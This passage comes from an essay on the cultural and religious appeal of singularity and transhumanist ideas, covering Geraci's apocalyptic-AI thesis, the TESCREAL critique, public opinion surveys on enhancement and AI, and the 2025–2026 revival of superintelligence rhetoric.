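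The informatic framing attracts mathematicians and programmers because it turns the mind into a problem they can state exactly. It also offers a way to survive death, because if a person is a pattern, a copy could outlast the body. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers, hoping that an AI can one day recreate him. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, gave this framing its own organisation.

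The robotic framing appeals to roboticists such as Moravec because it presents robots as our descendants. Goode (2018) points out in *Life, but not as we know it* that the word "robot" comes from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Films have mostly shown machines that either serve us or enslave us. Moravec called them children instead, which makes being replaced by them sound like leaving an inheritance.

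The hybrid framing lets people change and still be themselves. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had surgeons connect electrodes to a nerve in his arm in 2002, and he expects people to add computers to their brains without leaving their bodies. An army that wants better commanders also has a reason to prefer computers that work with people over computers that replace them. The US defence research agency ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider in 1962, and he used its money to support Douglas Engelbart's work.

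People's work affects what they know as well as what they want. Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades and doubts that they will replace people soon, perhaps because he has seen many robots fail.

### Geraci's argument about apocalypse

In the best-known account of this appeal, *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argues that popular books on robotics and AI share a structure with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He focuses on Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe the structure in four parts in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

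| Element | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Evil powers make good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God will soon found a perfect kingdom | Technology will soon create a paradise in cyberspace |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

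Evolution takes God's place as the power that makes the outcome certain. Some details match too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world, and Moravec similarly expects a comfortable retirement on Earth before minds leave biology behind and spread through space. He and Kurzweil also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

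Geraci argues that such promises bring prestige and money. William Bainbridge, who promoted converging technologies at the US National Science Foundation, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make uploading possible. Kurzweil spoke in Congress for a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with doubling federal spending on the field. In 2007, a congressional committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity in a report on nanotechnology. Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with funding from Google.

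These people clearly had access to power, but their influence is harder to show. Chip makers, chemists and universities also wanted money for nanotechnology, so Congress might have raised the budget even if nobody had mentioned transcending biology. Geraci also treats a 2008 special report in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 readers in engineering, as a sign of the movement's importance. But most of the report's contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible, so it shows only that engineers had heard of the idea.

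Geraci's evidence is strongest on what the authors wrote. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and did fieldwork among transhumanists in Second Life, an online virtual world. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, recalls him attending a seminar there on transhumanism and religion in 2007 and many similar events over the next two years. But people who choose to meet in a virtual world are probably keener than most to leave the physical one. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although Moravec had worked there. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. He recruited them partly through robots.net, so they selected themselves, and some may have read the books without believing them.

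Prisco, a transhumanist who happily calls the movement a religion, objects to the first row of the table. He denies that he divides mind from body. He regards the body as a good machine and thinks engineers can build a better one. His complaint is fair, since someone can think that a mind needs a physical carrier and still want a more durable one. Geraci's structure suits uploading well, but it fits Warwick's cyborgs poorly because they keep their bodies. It also fits embryo selection poorly, because parents who choose an embryo do not expect a new world.

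A similar structure does not prove a common origin either. Hughes describes a Buddhist text in which a future Buddha founds a kingdom without war or want and people live for 80,000 years. The *Epic of Gilgamesh*, older than any book of the Bible, tells of a king who seeks immortality and fails. People in many cultures have wanted to live longer in a better world, so Moravec and Kurzweil need not have taken the idea from Christianity. Growing up in the United States would still have made the Christian version familiar to them.

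### Robots with a Buddha-nature

Geraci uses a comparison with Japan to argue that these hopes are not universal. In Shinto, the native Japanese religion, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci argues that these traditions help the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life without needing a story about escaping the body.

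The contrast shows that people can find religious meaning in robots without expecting an apocalypse. It is weaker evidence that religion causes the difference, because Japan and the United States also differ in their industries, popular culture and supply of workers. Mori's remark implies less than it seems to, since he thinks everything has the Buddha-nature and has denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci wanted much more data on Japan and said nobody knew how Indian traditions might affect robotics. He later wrote a book comparing India with the United States.

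Journalists and friends kept asking Vinge whether the singularity was just a "Rapture of the Nerds". He replied that Digital Gaia, one of his scenarios, in which networked sensors and processors fill the world, resembles animism, the belief that spirits inhabit ordinary things, more than apocalypse. He thought people could find religious analogies everywhere because technology now bears on the deepest questions about the mind. If he is right, an idea's resemblance to one religion is weak evidence of where it came from.

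### The Rapture and the timetable

In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals understand it, Christ suddenly takes living believers up from the Earth. Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson popularized the idea in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). They expected the last days within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Seven years of growing chaos would follow the Rapture, then Christ's thousand-year reign, and finally a new heaven and earth.

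Lindsey and Kurzweil both say that the change will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know beforehand. Kurzweil also discusses Smart's suggestion that advanced civilisations create new universes and leave this one, much as Lindsey's believers leave the Earth. The largest difference is that Lindsey's believers can only accept Christ and wait, while people in Kurzweil's story build the technology that changes the world, at least until machines take over. Lindsey also makes salvation depend on faith, whereas Kurzweil offers it to anyone who can get the technology.

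Some people could still be excluded under that condition. Moravec warned that a being unable to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this might be the usual fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes thinks that most people who expect a singularity also expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines.

### Politics inside the movement

Hughes links the singularity's appeal to politics. If technology advances by itself, nobody needs a government to bring the future about, so the idea suits libertarians. In the late 1980s the philosopher Max More and his Extropians combined transhumanism with a wish to replace the state with markets. The investor Peter Thiel, who held similar views, later became the main backer of the Singularity Institute.

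Most transhumanists did not share those politics. Hughes surveyed the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians combined by two to one. Yet he says that libertarians and supporters of the singularity won control of the association's board in 2009 and used Thiel's money to become dominant in the wider movement. If he is right, donors had more influence than members over which version of the future the public heard about. Hughes belonged to the losing side and co-founded a rival institute, so his account is not neutral. His surveys covered only one association, which had about 5,000 members.

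His 2007 survey also complicates the religious reading. About two-thirds of members called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort, not divine help. Geraci can reply that a movement may function as a religion even if its members don't believe in God. But defining religion this broadly makes his claim easier to defend and less surprising.

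### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, put a related history at the centre of their argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The paper groups together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and takes the acronym from their initials.

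Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists kept the aim of producing better humans and replaced selective breeding with new technology. They trace shared members, donors and ideas from transhumanism through the other six movements to the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, the movements' ideals help justify a race to build this technology that exploits workers, concentrates power and harms marginalised groups now, in the name of a future utopia. They also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined set of uses, and they recommend building narrower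 systems.

Hughes answered the charge of eugenics in 2012, writing that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom and look back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected authoritarian eugenics. In 2023 Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument, calling it a conspiracy theory that relies on guilt by association and ignores left-wing futurists.

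Reproductive freedom is a good answer to anyone who equates embryo selection with forced sterilisation, but a weaker one to the worry that a market in embryos would spread the view that some people are worth more than others. The link from Huxley to today's laboratories is the weakest part of the argument, because companies have plenty of reasons to build AI that have nothing to do with him, such as profit. The group also contains people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky, for example, now campaigns against building superintelligence at all. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that those who predict doom from superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation. Both groups make the technology sound powerful, but only those who predict doom want the laboratories to stop. The point about testing is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the history of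 eugenics.

### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most people like medical uses of these technologies and distrust enhancement. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* (2018), a Pew Research Center report on 2,537 American adults, found that 72 per cent approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19 per cent approved of doing it to make the baby more intelligent.

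People are more open to choosing among embryos than to editing genes. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,800 Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could slightly raise their child's chance of attending a top college. About 38 per cent said they would probably screen embryos, and 28 per cent said they would probably edit genes. This may explain why companies can sell embryo scores while most of the public rejects designer babies.

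Brain implants divide opinion in the same way. For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Pew asked 10,260 American adults about chips that would let healthy people process information much faster. 13 per cent thought their widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were mostly unsure. But 77 per cent favoured using chips to help paralysed people move.

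Doubts about AI are common too. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, in which 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64 per cent said it should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

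All these samples come from one country, and few respondents had probably thought much about superhuman AI before a pollster asked. Still, people who write about the singularity clearly have different hopes from the average American. Goode argues that the public needs vivid stories as well as facts to be drawn into a debate about something so technical. But many of the available stories are about machines that rebel, which may be part of the problem.

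### How the words changed in 2025 and 2026

For about a decade, many researchers avoided the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and Bostrom avoided the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) because of its utopian associations.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, revived the term in June 2025 with an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", and described the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he also expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Altman kept two of Eden's three elements, acceleration and superintelligence, and gave up most of the third, discontinuity. Calling the singularity "gentle" makes the idea easier to accept, but it removes much of what Ulam meant by "singularity".

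"Superintelligence" spread even further. Meta named a division after it in the summer of 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" used through devices such as glasses. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Zuckerberg used the word for a helpful product, while the institute used it for a possible threat to humanity. "Recursive self-improvement" moved from essays like Yudkowsky's into company statements. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "is starting to happen across the industry".

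Governments followed in September 2026. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks, evidently without agreeing on what the talks were about. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

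The new vocabulary favours the informatic framing. In his essay, Altman imagines robots that run the whole supply chain and build more robots, people who choose to "plug in", and an industry that is building "a brain for the world". He thus includes the robotic, hybrid and cybernetic framings, but as results of progress in software. The biological framing hardly appears in the essay. Companies that score embryos promise parents a cleverer child, without claiming to start a new era. Someone who first learns of these ideas from the AI laboratories could easily conclude that the singularity has always been about AI.

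### What an account of appeal can show

In *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies. Both begin with a flawed world and a prophecy, then pass through tribulation, a threat to humanity's existence and a rescue, and end in utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Fitting this pattern doesn't make a belief false. An astronomer who correctly warned that an asteroid was about to hit the Earth, and then helped to divert it, would fit most of it too. Rejecting a belief because it fits the pattern is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. Geraci mostly avoids this mistake, since he says that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter whether or not they are plausible.

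Knowing why a framing attracts someone can reasonably change how much weight we give their opinion. Suppose that someone who fears death has an 80 per cent chance of believing that uploading will work, whether or not it will. Their belief is then no evidence either way. If the chance were 80 per cent when uploading will work and 40 per cent when it won't, their belief would double the odds that it will. The belief doesn't count against uploading in either case. The same reasoning applies to sceptics, who may reject the idea because they find it repellent or because they sell a competing product.

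Knowing what people want also helps us look for their mistakes. Critics have long suspected that forecasters choose dates just early enough to save themselves from death. Kurzweil, for example, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no sign that the dates clustered around the end of the forecasters' expected lives. But more than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Forecasters may therefore be influenced less by fear of death than by what makes a prediction interesting. Twenty years is soon enough to matter, but far enough away that nobody has to say exactly how it will happen.
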